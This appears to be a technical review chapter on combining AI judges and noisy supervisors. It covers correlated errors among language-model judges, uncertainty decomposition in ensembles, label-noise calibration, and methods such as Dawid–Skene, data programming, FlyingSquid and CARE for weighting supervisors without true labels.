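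Wrong answer keys can also make models look more similar than they are, since several models may give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. The effect grows as models improve. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong and every model answers those questions correctly. Those questions would make up 7.5% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 60%, but 30% of those of a model that scores 90%. This could partly explain why measured similarity rises with accuracy, even if the models' real mistakes stay just as varied.

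Such problems appear in several of the tests. The ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark included two about a document the models had not been given, one about a recent ruling and one with an answer option that contradicted itself. Of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had given the same answer as the panel. Some of these answers may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

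Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the answer key for their Fermi questions and flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors. Removing those items changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so errors in the key were not the main reason the models erred together. RewardBench also has more clear-cut answers than ChaosNLI, and its effective number was slightly lower.

### Comparing the vote with the best or the average judge

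Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families judged answers better than a single large model, at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli says this does not contradict the results for the nine judges, because Verga and colleagues compared the panel with the average judge. However, they describe comparing it with a single large judge, which need not be the average or the best available.

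The vote's advantage depends heavily on whether it is compared with the average model or the best one. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the original items, and the vote was 4.5 points better than that but almost no better than the best judge. In the Colombian test, the vote beat the average model by almost ten points and was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models.

Finding the best judge requires items with known answers, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of Kohli's judges on SNLI, at 84.2%, but on the MNLI items it was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel's vote. A panel can therefore be a reasonable choice when nobody knows which judge to trust, even if one of its members would have done better alone.

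Known answers can also help choose the panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less accurate judges whose errors differed more. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy and the replacements between 15th and 32nd, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate.

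## What disagreement reveals about uncertainty

When there are too few known answers to check every verdict, disagreement between ensemble members can help identify which verdicts to doubt. How well this works depends on why the members disagree and how much of their error they share.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and shrinks as data accumulate. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has only aleatoric uncertainty about the next toss, and watching more tosses would not reduce it. Someone who has tossed a bent coin only twice also has epistemic uncertainty about how bent it is, which more tosses would reduce.

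Noisy labels blur the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If annotators label 20% of cat photographs "dog" at random, even a perfect model of the labelling process cannot predict the next cat's label with certainty. More labels of the same kind would not reduce this uncertainty, so it counts as aleatoric, although a careful annotator would have no doubt about the animal. Collier and colleagues treat label noise as aleatoric. Their network estimates how noisy each image's label is likely to be and which classes annotators tend to confuse. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 79.3%. They combine the method with a deep ensemble to cover epistemic uncertainty as well.

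### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question to which a model gives "yes" a probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average = average member entropy + mutual information.

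The mutual information measures how much a predicted label depends on which member made the prediction. It is zero if all members give the same probabilities, and it is never negative because the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as high as the members' average entropy. It equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Fort and colleagues used to compare networks trained from different random starts. People commonly interpret the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, as epistemic uncertainty.

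| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| All 0.95, correct answer "no" | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both of the top rows, whether the members are all uncertain or make opposite predictions. Splitting the uncertainty into its two parts distinguishes these cases. In the bottom row, both parts are small even though the members are wrong, because they are confident and agree.

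Separating disagreement from the members' own uncertainty requires each member to give probabilities. A vote for a single label has zero entropy, so all 0.97 bits of entropy in a three-to-two vote are attributed to disagreement, even if all five members were guessing.

Neither part requires the correct answer, so forecasters can calculate both before an event happens. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) calculates both for forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It measures disagreement by the variance of the members' predictions instead of mutual information.

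### What noisy labels do to each part

Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, give a formula for what a model trained with cross-entropy learns from noisy labels. Suppose a label in a task with K classes is wrong with probability ω, and the errors spread evenly over the other classes. If the true probability of a class is g, the model learns to give it the probability

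g̃ = [1 − ωK/(K − 1)] × g + ω/(K − 1).

In a ten-class task with 40% label noise, a clear photograph of a cat has a true "cat" probability of 1, but a model that has learned the noisy labels perfectly gives "cat" 0.6 and each other class 0.044. The entropy of its prediction is 2.24 bits instead of zero, even though the photograph is unambiguous. If every member of the ensemble learns the labels equally well, all of this entropy appears as member entropy and none as disagreement.

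Olmin and Lindsten prove that this kind of noise always raises the average entropy, even if ω varies between inputs. In a small two-class test, flipping 20% of the training labels lowered accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.4%, but made the predicted probabilities clearly less certain.

Disagreement responds less predictably to label noise. With limited data, members can fit the noise in different ways and disagree more, but once they have all memorised a wrong label, both parts of the uncertainty vanish for that example. Before that, Köhler and colleagues saw the members' spread briefly fall and then rise as the networks switched from predicting the true classes of mislabelled images to predicting the wrong labels they were memorising.

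Systematic noise can produce the bottom row of the table above if supervisors mark a certain kind of wrong answer as correct 95% of the time and every member learns this rate. The members would then give these wrong answers the same probability as correct answers of another kind that supervisors also mark as correct 95% of the time. More examples from the same supervisors would bring the members closer together in both cases, so more data remove uncertainty about how supervisors label answers, not about whether the answers are correct.

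### Calibration to the labels and to the truth

The model in the cat example gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and is right every time. It is calibrated to the noisy labels but badly underconfident about the true labels. Olmin and Lindsten prove that, under their noise model, a model that fits the noisy labels perfectly is never calibrated to the clean ones.

Some loss functions make the best answer insensitive to random label flips, but they do not ensure correct probabilities. Mean absolute error, for example, favours a model that gives every yes-or-no question a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The model's answers can still be accurate, but its probabilities are wrong wherever the question is truly uncertain.

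Checking calibration against noisy labels has the same flaw. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study annotators who label a true "no" as "yes" with probability a, and a true "yes" as "yes" with probability b. Among examples where the true share of "yes" is m, an annotator's expected share of "yes" labels is

a + (b − a)m.

One of their simulations has three annotators whose errors are independent. They mislabel 8%, 13% and 18% of the true "no" cases and 16%, 11% and 6% of the true "yes" cases. If 90% of a group of examples are truly "yes", an average of 81.4% of the annotators' labels are "yes", and their majority vote is "yes" for 87.6% of the examples. A model that correctly assigns these examples a 90% probability of "yes" would therefore look overconfident against either figure. More examples would make both estimates more precise,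 but they would still be too low. The majority vote is closer to 90% because two annotators rarely mislabel the same example, which would change if their errors were correlated.

People often try to correct a model's probabilities after training. One method groups examples with similar predictions and replaces each group's predictions with its average label. Hanada and Futami tried this with averaged noisy labels on four datasets, using models trained on the original labels. They measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and true frequencies, in percentage points.

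| Prediction task | Before recalibration | Using noisy labels | Using corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Credit default | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Mortgage applications | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Use of medical care | 10.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

Recalibrating to the noisy labels increased the gap on three datasets and barely changed it on the fourth. The correction replaces each label A (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") with (A − a)/(b − a), whose expected value equals the true label. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, a "yes" counts as 1.125 and a "no" as −0.125. Individual values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but their average over many examples is close to the average of the true labels.

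The simulated noise suited this correction because the error rates depended only on the true class. Hanada and Futami also used labels that people had given to CIFAR-10 photographs, where error rates may depend on more than the true class. Recalibrating to the average human label improved the model's calibration measured against those labels but worsened it against the dataset's original labels, and the correction reversed both changes.

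*LWCal* (2026) also warns that standard recalibration can be unreliable with noisy labels. Its method gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's own predictions. That can help with scattered mistakes, but not with mistakes the model has already learned from its supervisors, because its predictions would match those wrong labels.

### Deep ensembles on unfamiliar data

In early work on deep ensembles, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that they gave well-calibrated probabilities on standard classification and regression tasks. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) then compared several methods on data that differed from the training data. Models are often overconfident on such data, but deep ensembles were less overconfident than the other methods.

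A natural explanation is that training data make members agree on familiar inputs but do not constrain their predictions on others. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* with a variance-based split of ensemble uncertainty into disagreement between members and the average uncertainty of single members. They compared CIFAR-10 images with images of the same ten classes from another source and ran similar tests on ImageNet.

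Ensemble members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images. But the extra disagreement almost disappeared when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which single members were equally uncertain. The remaining differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement rose because the unfamiliar images included more that each network was already uncertain about, so it added little warning beyond the networks' own probabilities.

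A single larger network could also match the ensemble. The ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set, and so did one wider network. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so lower is better. The two approaches helped on much the same images. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. More generally, ensembles performed on unfamiliar data as one would expect of single networks that did equally well on familiar data. This was also true of ensembles that combined different architectures.

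Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a dependable way to improve a network, since training one large network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Their finding also concerns learners trained on the same labels. A larger network can replace those learners, but it cannot add the information that another labeller would.

Two recent papers examine what disagreement in a deep ensemble measures. A model could have turned out differently with different training data or a different random start. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) estimates both effects and notes that deep ensembles capture only the randomness of training, which appeared to be the larger part in its experiments. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that when the training objective determines the solution, ensemble members converge and their disagreement falls below the true epistemic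 uncertainty. When the objective leaves the solution open, disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and its size depends on a setting of the training procedure. Real ensembles fall between these idealised cases, so disagreement may still be useful on a given task, but the theorems give reason to doubt that its size measures how much knowledge is missing.

In ensembles of some kinds of network, members barely disagree even when their predictions are unreliable. Graph neural networks predict properties of connected items, such as sensors along a road, by mixing information from neighbouring items. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that this mixing made separately trained members very similar. On shifted data, their errors grew but they continued to agree, and ensembling improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how well predicted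 probabilities fit the outcomes, by less than 3%.

### Disagreement between reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between ensemble members could reduce how much human feedback a reward model needs. The models predicted which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person would prefer. Each member started from the same pretrained language model, with its own randomly initialized final layer, and trained on its own random selection of the comparisons.

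The ensemble could request human labels for 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000. At each step it received 16 random comparisons and chose one. One strategy chose the comparison on which members' predictions varied most, another chose the one whose predicted outcome was closest to 50:50, and a third followed the preferences of a randomly drawn member. None produced a significantly more accurate model than choosing at random.

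A 50:50 prediction may mean that people have no consistent preference between the two summaries, so one more label would add little information. Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement should avoid such cases, since the members can agree that a comparison is a toss-up. To find out why this method had not helped, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from this "oracle", so they could measure the ensemble's error on every comparison.

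The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. Even at that peak, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variance. The averaged predictions were still well calibrated, so good calibration did not mean that disagreement reliably indicated where the members were wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspect the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, where reward models were trained from scratch, had found that choosing by disagreement helped on about three quarters of tasks. But Gleave and Irving tested only one language task, and random selection may be unusually hard to beat there. The oracle test may also make disagreement look more useful than it is, because any mistake the oracle learned from the human labellers counts as correct.

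### Why disagreement tracks error only weakly

The split into shared error c and member-specific error u shows how a weak relationship can arise. If both average zero, the expected squared error of J members' mean is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, as before, while Afrin and Shihab give

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

Disagreement, measured here as the variance of the members' scores around their mean, depends only on the member-specific error. Suppose ten members have a shared error variance of 30 on every answer, while their member-specific variance is 20 on some answers and 120 on others. Disagreement is six times higher on the second group (108 against 18), but the squared error of the mean is only about 31% higher (42 against 32).

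Disagreement is more informative if shared errors grow on the same answers as member-specific errors, as they might on difficult questions, but the formulas don't guarantee this. When comparing different ensembles, the one with less disagreement can even have the larger error. Consider two ten-member ensembles in which each member has an error variance of 100. If the members share 30 of that variance, the ensemble has a disagreement of 63 and a squared error of 37. If they share 90, it has a disagreement of 9 and a squared error of 91.

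Ensemble size also matters. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on models that approximate engineering simulations, notes that estimates of the spread are less stable in small ensembles. This may be why disagreement tracked error better with 42 reward models than with three. But even when it is estimated more precisely, the spread still reflects only member-specific error.

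### Why scores cannot reveal shared error

No cleverer statistic can extract the shared error from the scores alone. Let q be the true quality of an answer and e_j the error of member j, so that the member's score is

r_j = q + e_j.

Now choose any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

r_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h).

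Every score is the same as before, and so are the mean, the disagreement and anything else calculated from the scores. But the error of the ensemble's mean has changed by −h. The two descriptions fit the scores equally well, and collecting more scores will not show which is right.

Suppose three reward models score an answer 8, 7 and 9. The answer may deserve an 8, with errors of 0, −1 and 1. Or it may deserve a 4 but have a confident tone that adds four points to each score, making the errors 4, 3 and 5. A person who knows the subject could tell these cases apart by reading the answer.

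The proof leaves two options, an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors behave. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in an outside measure looks exactly like an error that all members share, so using one stronger model as the measure can make an ensemble appear worse than it is. Using two measures with independent errors removes this distortion, because only errors that appear under both count. They suggest pairing measures that work differently, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge, since two similar language models may make the same mistakes.

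### Choosing which cases to review

Disagreement can still be useful for deciding which cases to check first. *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, 2023) distinguishes calibration from ranking, which means giving correct predictions more confidence than incorrect ones. An ensemble that assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated if 70% are right, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which answers to check first. An ensemble that assigns 99% to correct answers and 95% to wrong ones is badly calibrated but ranks them perfectly. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that softens or sharpens all predictions by the same factor, does not improve the ranking.

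Label noise can also ruin calibration without changing how questions rank by confidence. Uniform random flips on yes-or-no questions preserve the ranking, but it can change if the flip rate varies across questions. For example, a clear "yes" with 30% label noise gets a probability of 0.70, while a question with a true probability of 0.80 and 5% noise gets 0.77, so the clear case looks more doubtful.

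The best measure for ranking cases depends on the purpose. A reviewer looking for wrong verdicts needs to see the cases where every member gives 0.5, because those verdicts are wrong half the time even though the members agree. The entropy of the averaged prediction is high for both these and the disputed cases. Someone choosing examples to label for further training has more reason to rank by disagreement alone, because the model learns little from another label on a case that every member puts at 0.5.

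The unanimous verdicts of Kohli's panel of nine judges were wrong 9% of the time, which leaves an error rate of 37% among the 681 items on which the judges split. Reviewing every split item would find 251 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts, compared with about 191 for the same number of items chosen at random. The other 29 wrong verdicts were unanimous, so a reviewer who starts with the most disputed items would reach them last, if at all. Checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts as well would show how common such errors are. If the error rate is near 9%, a sample of 200 would be enough to estimate it to within about four percentage points.

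## Weighting supervisors without knowing the true answers

Giving better supervisors more weight usually makes a vote more accurate, but measuring a supervisor's accuracy directly requires the true answers. Agreement between supervisors provides an indirect measure. If supervisors are usually right and make unrelated mistakes, the ones that agree most with the others are probably the most accurate. Estimates based on agreement become unreliable when supervisors agree for reasons other than being right.

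### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their motivating example was patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may never be available. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating how often each supervisor gets them wrong.

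1. Guess the label of every item from the votes. If two of three supervisors answer "yes", the guess might be a 67% probability of "yes".
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out each supervisor's error rates, separately for true "yes" and true "no" items. An item with a 67% probability of "yes" counts as 0.67 of a "yes" item and 0.33 of a "no" item. The same count gives the overall share of "yes" items.
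3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability of "yes" is proportional to

(share of "yes" items) × P(vote 1 | yes) × … × P(vote J | yes),

and the probability of "no" has the same form. Suppose half of the items are "yes", and supervisors with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% vote "yes", "no" and "no". The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for "yes" and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for "no", apart from the common factor of one half. The probability of "yes" is therefore 80%, although "no" won the vote.

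An example with three independent supervisors, A, B and C, shows how the algorithm estimates error rates. Their accuracies are 80%, 70% and 75%, half of the items are "yes", and each supervisor errs equally often on both classes. With a very large number of items, A agrees with the majority 83.5% of the time, B 78.5% and C 81.5%. If the algorithm starts from the majority label, these are its first estimates of their accuracy. They are too high because each supervisor's own vote counts toward the majority label. One more round lowers them to 80.3%, 73.5% and 77.6%, and further rounds bring them to the true values.

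Each round either raises the probability of the observed votes under the model or leaves it unchanged. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". However, a mirror-image solution, in which every "yes" is really a "no" and every supervisor is usually wrong, fits the votes equally well. Starting from the majority vote normally avoids it. The algorithm is still used for crowdsourced labels, for example in Toloka's *DawidSkene*.

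### Data programming

In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to labelling functions, which are rules that people write as short programs. One of their tasks was to decide whether a sentence states that a gene causes a disease. One function might look up the gene and disease in a database, while another might search the sentence for a phrase that suggests the answer. A function can abstain when its rule does not apply.

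In the basic model, function i gives a label with probability β_i, and that label is correct with probability α_i. Given the true label, the function therefore has three possible outputs:

- the correct label, with probability β_i α_i
- the wrong label, with probability β_i (1 − α_i)
- no label, with probability 1 − β_i.

Multiplying these probabilities over all the functions gives the probability of a set of outputs for each possible true label. The true label is unknown, so the method adds the probabilities for both labels. It then searches for the values of α and β that make the whole collection of outputs most likely. Finally, it trains a new model with the inferred label probabilities as soft labels.

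Ratner and colleagues compared data programming with an ordered list of the same functions, in which the first function that applied supplied the label. Experts had often spent weeks tuning the list. On three tasks that extracted facts from news and scientific papers, data programming's F1 score was on average 2.34 points higher than the list's. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a software system. In a user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel than by labelling examples by hand, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than those trained on seven hours of hand labelling.

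Dawid–Skene and the basic version of data programming both assume that supervisors' errors are independent given the true label y:

P(v₁, …, v_J | y) = P(v₁ | y) × … × P(v_J | y).

Supervisors can still agree often under this assumption, because their votes all depend on the true label. But given the true label, one supervisor's vote must give no further information about another's. A group of items that all supervisors find difficult is enough to violate the assumption.

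The 2016 paper also proves that the trained model's error can fall as fast with more unlabelled examples as it would with more labelled ones. The proof also assumes that, once the functions' votes are known, an example's features give no further information about its true label. This assumption excludes systematic noise that the trained model could learn. For example, it doesn't hold if all the functions fail on long sentences, because sentence length then gives information about the true label beyond what the votes provide.

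### Three accuracies from three agreement rates

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced FlyingSquid, a system that replaces the repeated estimation with a direct calculation. The calculation is simplest when "yes" and "no" are equally common and each supervisor errs equally often on both.

Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Let y be the true label and v_i the vote of supervisor i. The product v_i y is +1 when the supervisor is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

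a_i = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1.

A supervisor that guesses has an a of 0, and a perfect one has an a of 1. Nobody can observe v_i y, but anyone can multiply two votes together. Since y² is always 1,

v_i v_j = (v_i y)(v_j y).

If the two supervisors' errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

average of v_i v_j = a_i a_j.

The left-hand side needs no true labels. It equals the share of items on which the two supervisors agree minus the share on which they disagree. For A, B and C, whose a values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the three pairs give

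a_A a_B = 0.24, a_A a_C = 0.30, a_B a_C = 0.20.

These correspond to agreement on 62%, 65% and 60% of items. Multiplying the two equations that contain a_A and dividing by the one that does not leaves

a_A² = (0.24 × 0.30) / 0.20 = 0.36,

so a_A is 0.6 and A's accuracy is 80%. The same steps give a_B² = 0.16 and a_C² = 0.25, which correspond to accuracies of 70% and 75%.

The equations give only the size of each a, because reversing all three signs leaves every product unchanged. FlyingSquid determines the signs by assuming that supervisors are better than chance on average. With more than three supervisors, it repeats the calculation for different trios and takes the mean or median of the results. Fu and colleagues found that FlyingSquid was 170 times faster on average than earlier methods on tasks with simple dependencies, and that the final models were as good or better.

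The calculation can need a lot of unlabeled data. With 1,000 items, a measured product of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.06, which alone would put A's estimated accuracy anywhere between 76% and 86%.

Unequal error rates on the two classes also distort the result. If d_i is supervisor i's accuracy on "yes" items minus its accuracy on "no" items, and the classes are equally common, the average product is a_i a_j + d_i d_j. Two supervisors that both lean towards "yes" therefore look more accurate than they are. Dawid–Skene avoids this problem by estimating separate error rates for each class.

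### Shared errors look like accuracy

Now suppose that A and B have the same accuracies as before but share some of their mistakes. They are both wrong on 12.5% of items instead of the 6% expected from independent errors, and the average product of their votes is 0.50 instead of 0.24. C's errors are still independent of theirs, so the other two products stay the same. The method now calculates

a_A² = (0.50 × 0.30) / 0.20 = 0.75,
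a_B² = (0.50 × 0.20) / 0.30 = 0.33,
a_C² = (0.30 × 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.12.

| Supervisor | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when A and B share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 79% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 67% |

The estimates for A and B rise because the method treats their extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. C's estimate falls because C does not share that extra agreement, although it is the only supervisor whose vote adds independent information. This happens even when the dependence is not extreme. The correlation between A's and B's errors is 0.35, slightly below the average of 0.39 between Kohli's nine language-model judges.

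The mistaken estimates make the combined labels slightly less accurate and the probabilities assigned to them far too high. A outweighs B and C together, so the combined label is always A's, which is right 80% of the time, compared with 81.25% for a simple majority vote. When A and B agree and C disagrees, the method assigns a 96% probability to A and B's answer, but that answer is right only 62.5% of the time.

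The votes would not reveal the mistake, because three independent supervisors with accuracies of 93%, 79% and 67% would produce every pattern of votes exactly as often as A, B and C do. Dawid–Skene would therefore converge to the same wrong accuracies, and adding unlabelled items would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

### Learning which supervisors depend on each other

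A fourth supervisor can reveal the problem. Suppose D is 80% accurate and its errors are independent of the others'. Estimating A's accuracy from the trio A, C and D gives 80%, while using A, B and D gives 93%. The two estimates should be equal if all errors are independent, so the difference suggests that A's and B's errors are correlated.

Users can also specify dependencies between supervisors. *Data Programming* lets them mark two supervisors as near-duplicates, or one as correcting or reinforcing another, and the model then learns how strong each dependency is. Adding this information raised F1 by 2.3 points on a task that tagged mentions of diseases. FlyingSquid also takes a map of dependencies from the user, and it forms its trios from supervisors that are independent according to the map.

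Specifying by hand which supervisors are linked becomes impractical when there are many of them, since 100 supervisors form 4,950 pairs. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) estimates the links from the votes alone. The number of examples it needs grows more slowly than the number of possible links, provided that enough supervisors are better than chance. *Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis* (2017) instead looks for links in the code that defines the rules, and reports a gain of 3.81 F1 points over standard ways of learning the links. The code can show why two rules would fail together, but this approach doesn't help with human annotators or neural networks.

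*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) separates the statistical relationships between votes into two parts. One part is sparse, with few nonzero entries, and represents direct links between particular supervisors. The other has a simple overall pattern and represents the influence of the unknown true label on all the supervisors.

Methods that look for a few direct links between supervisors suit a set of rules in which some are near-copies, but they suit a panel of language models less well. Every pair of Kohli's judges had positively correlated errors, so there was no large group of independent judges to make a few unusual pairs stand out.

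### CARE and hidden influences on every judge

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding hidden influences, or confounders, to the model. A judge's score can depend on an answer's length, style or confident tone as well as its quality. If several judges react to length, their scores will move together even when quality stays the same.

CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. In a model with normally distributed scores and no hidden influences, an entry of this matrix is zero when two judges have no direct connection once all the others are taken into account. Hidden influences fill in many of these zeros. The matrix then has the form

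inverse covariance = S − L,

where S is sparse and contains direct links between judges, and L has low rank, which means that a few hidden factors can account for it. CARE estimates S and L together, then looks for quality among the hidden factors in L. It has two versions:

- *CARE-SVD*, for numerical scores, takes the factor that accounts for most of L as quality and uses it to weight the judges. This assumes that judges respond to quality more strongly than to any confounder.
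- *CARE-Tensor*, for verdicts and preferences, assumes that quality and the confounder can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. It divides the judges into three groups that are independent once both are known, and uses the relationships between all three groups to estimate the typical scores for each combination. This extends the three-supervisor calculation to groups of judges, with a confounder as well as a true label.

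Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 language models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges, and used human ratings as the truth. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on each of six datasets with numerical ratings. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, UltraFeedback. Relative to the plain average of the judges' scores there, the reduction was 9%.

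The results on verdicts and preferences were more mixed. The table shows accuracy on six datasets.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
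| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid–Skene was about 15 points worse than a majority vote on the two PKU datasets, slightly worse on SHP, and roughly three to ten points better on the other three. Estimating supervisors' reliability from their agreement can therefore give worse results than ignoring reliability. CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six datasets, while CARE-SVD lost to it on three. Zhao and colleagues say CARE was the most accurate method on five of the six, but they count whichever version did better, and someone without true labels would have to choose a version in advance.

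Another test used a dataset from earlier research, in which GPT-4 had added fake citations to answers without changing their meaning. The citations changed the combined score by an average of 0.23 points with CARE-SVD and 0.33 with plain averaging. A small change is not enough to show that a method works, because giving every answer the same score would produce no change, but the accuracy results suggest that CARE did more than flatten the scores.

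### What a model of dependence has to assume

CARE's mathematical guarantees require quality and the confounders to affect the judges in clearly different patterns. Formally, these patterns must be orthogonal, as they would be if each judge responded to only one factor. Small departures from orthogonality cause small errors. But if quality and a confident tone both raise every judge's score, their patterns overlap and cannot be orthogonal.

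Zhao and colleagues also calculate that when a model leaves out confounders, the error in the estimated pattern of quality is at most twice the confounders' combined strength divided by the strength of quality. This bound holds only if the confounders are at most half as strong as quality.

Yes-or-no votes cannot separate a shared error from the truth any more than numerical scores can. Suppose that every supervisor judges whether an answer sounds expert, and that this matches whether it is correct 80% of the time. Each supervisor recognises an expert-sounding answer 90% of the time, independently of the others. Every pair then has an average product of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the three-supervisor method reports an accuracy of 90%. Their true accuracy is

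0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

Adding supervisors of the same kind would not help, because every trio would give the same 90%. In a large ensemble, the combined label would identify expert-sounding answers almost perfectly and correct ones 80% of the time. The algorithm has recovered a hidden variable that explains the votes, but we can't determine from the votes whether that variable is correctness.

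Identifying which factor represents quality requires an outside assumption or outside data. By default, CARE-SVD assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence. Zhao and colleagues alternatively suggest choosing the factor that best matches a small set of human ratings, though the result then depends on whether those ratings are right.

### What clean labels add

A small set of trusted labels makes errors visible, including those that every supervisor makes. Ideally, it would also be used to estimate how often each pattern of votes occurs with each true label. Turkmen and colleagues note that the best possible rule picks the most probable label given all the votes, but that this requires the full joint distribution of errors. Nine supervisors can produce 512 patterns of yes-or-no votes, so a few hundred trusted labels would leave many patterns with no examples.

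For numerical scores, it is more practical to estimate only the variance of each supervisor's errors and the covariance of each pair, or 45 numbers for nine supervisors. People can first subtract each supervisor's average error, which removes a constant bias. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the remaining errors, w the list of weights and **1** a list of ones, the variance of the combined error is wᵀΣw. The weights that add up to one and minimise this variance are

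w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**).

At these weights, every supervisor's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one supervisor had a lower covariance than another, shifting a little weight from the other to it would reduce the variance of the combined error.

For example, suppose three supervisors each have an error variance of 1. The first two's errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the third's are independent of both. The best weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, which give the weighted average an error variance of 0.47, compared with 0.51 for equal weights. The independent supervisor gets nearly as much weight as the other two combined, whereas the three-supervisor method underrated C because it was independent.

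Estimated covariances can also produce bad weights when supervisors are very similar. For example, if two supervisors have error variances of 1 and 1.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the best weight for the less accurate one is 0.18. If the correlation is 0.9, its best weight is −0.35, so the formula subtracts its score. With only ten clean labels, a true correlation of 0.8 could easily be estimated as either 0.7 or 0.9. Forbidding negative weights, or moving the estimated correlations towards their average, makes these estimation errors less damaging.

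Good weights cannot add information that the supervisors lack, and even weights chosen using the correct answers helped Kohli's panel only a little. The weights that give the most accurate labels may also differ from those that best suit a particular student. Cui and colleagues set the weights in advance as part of the student's training loss.

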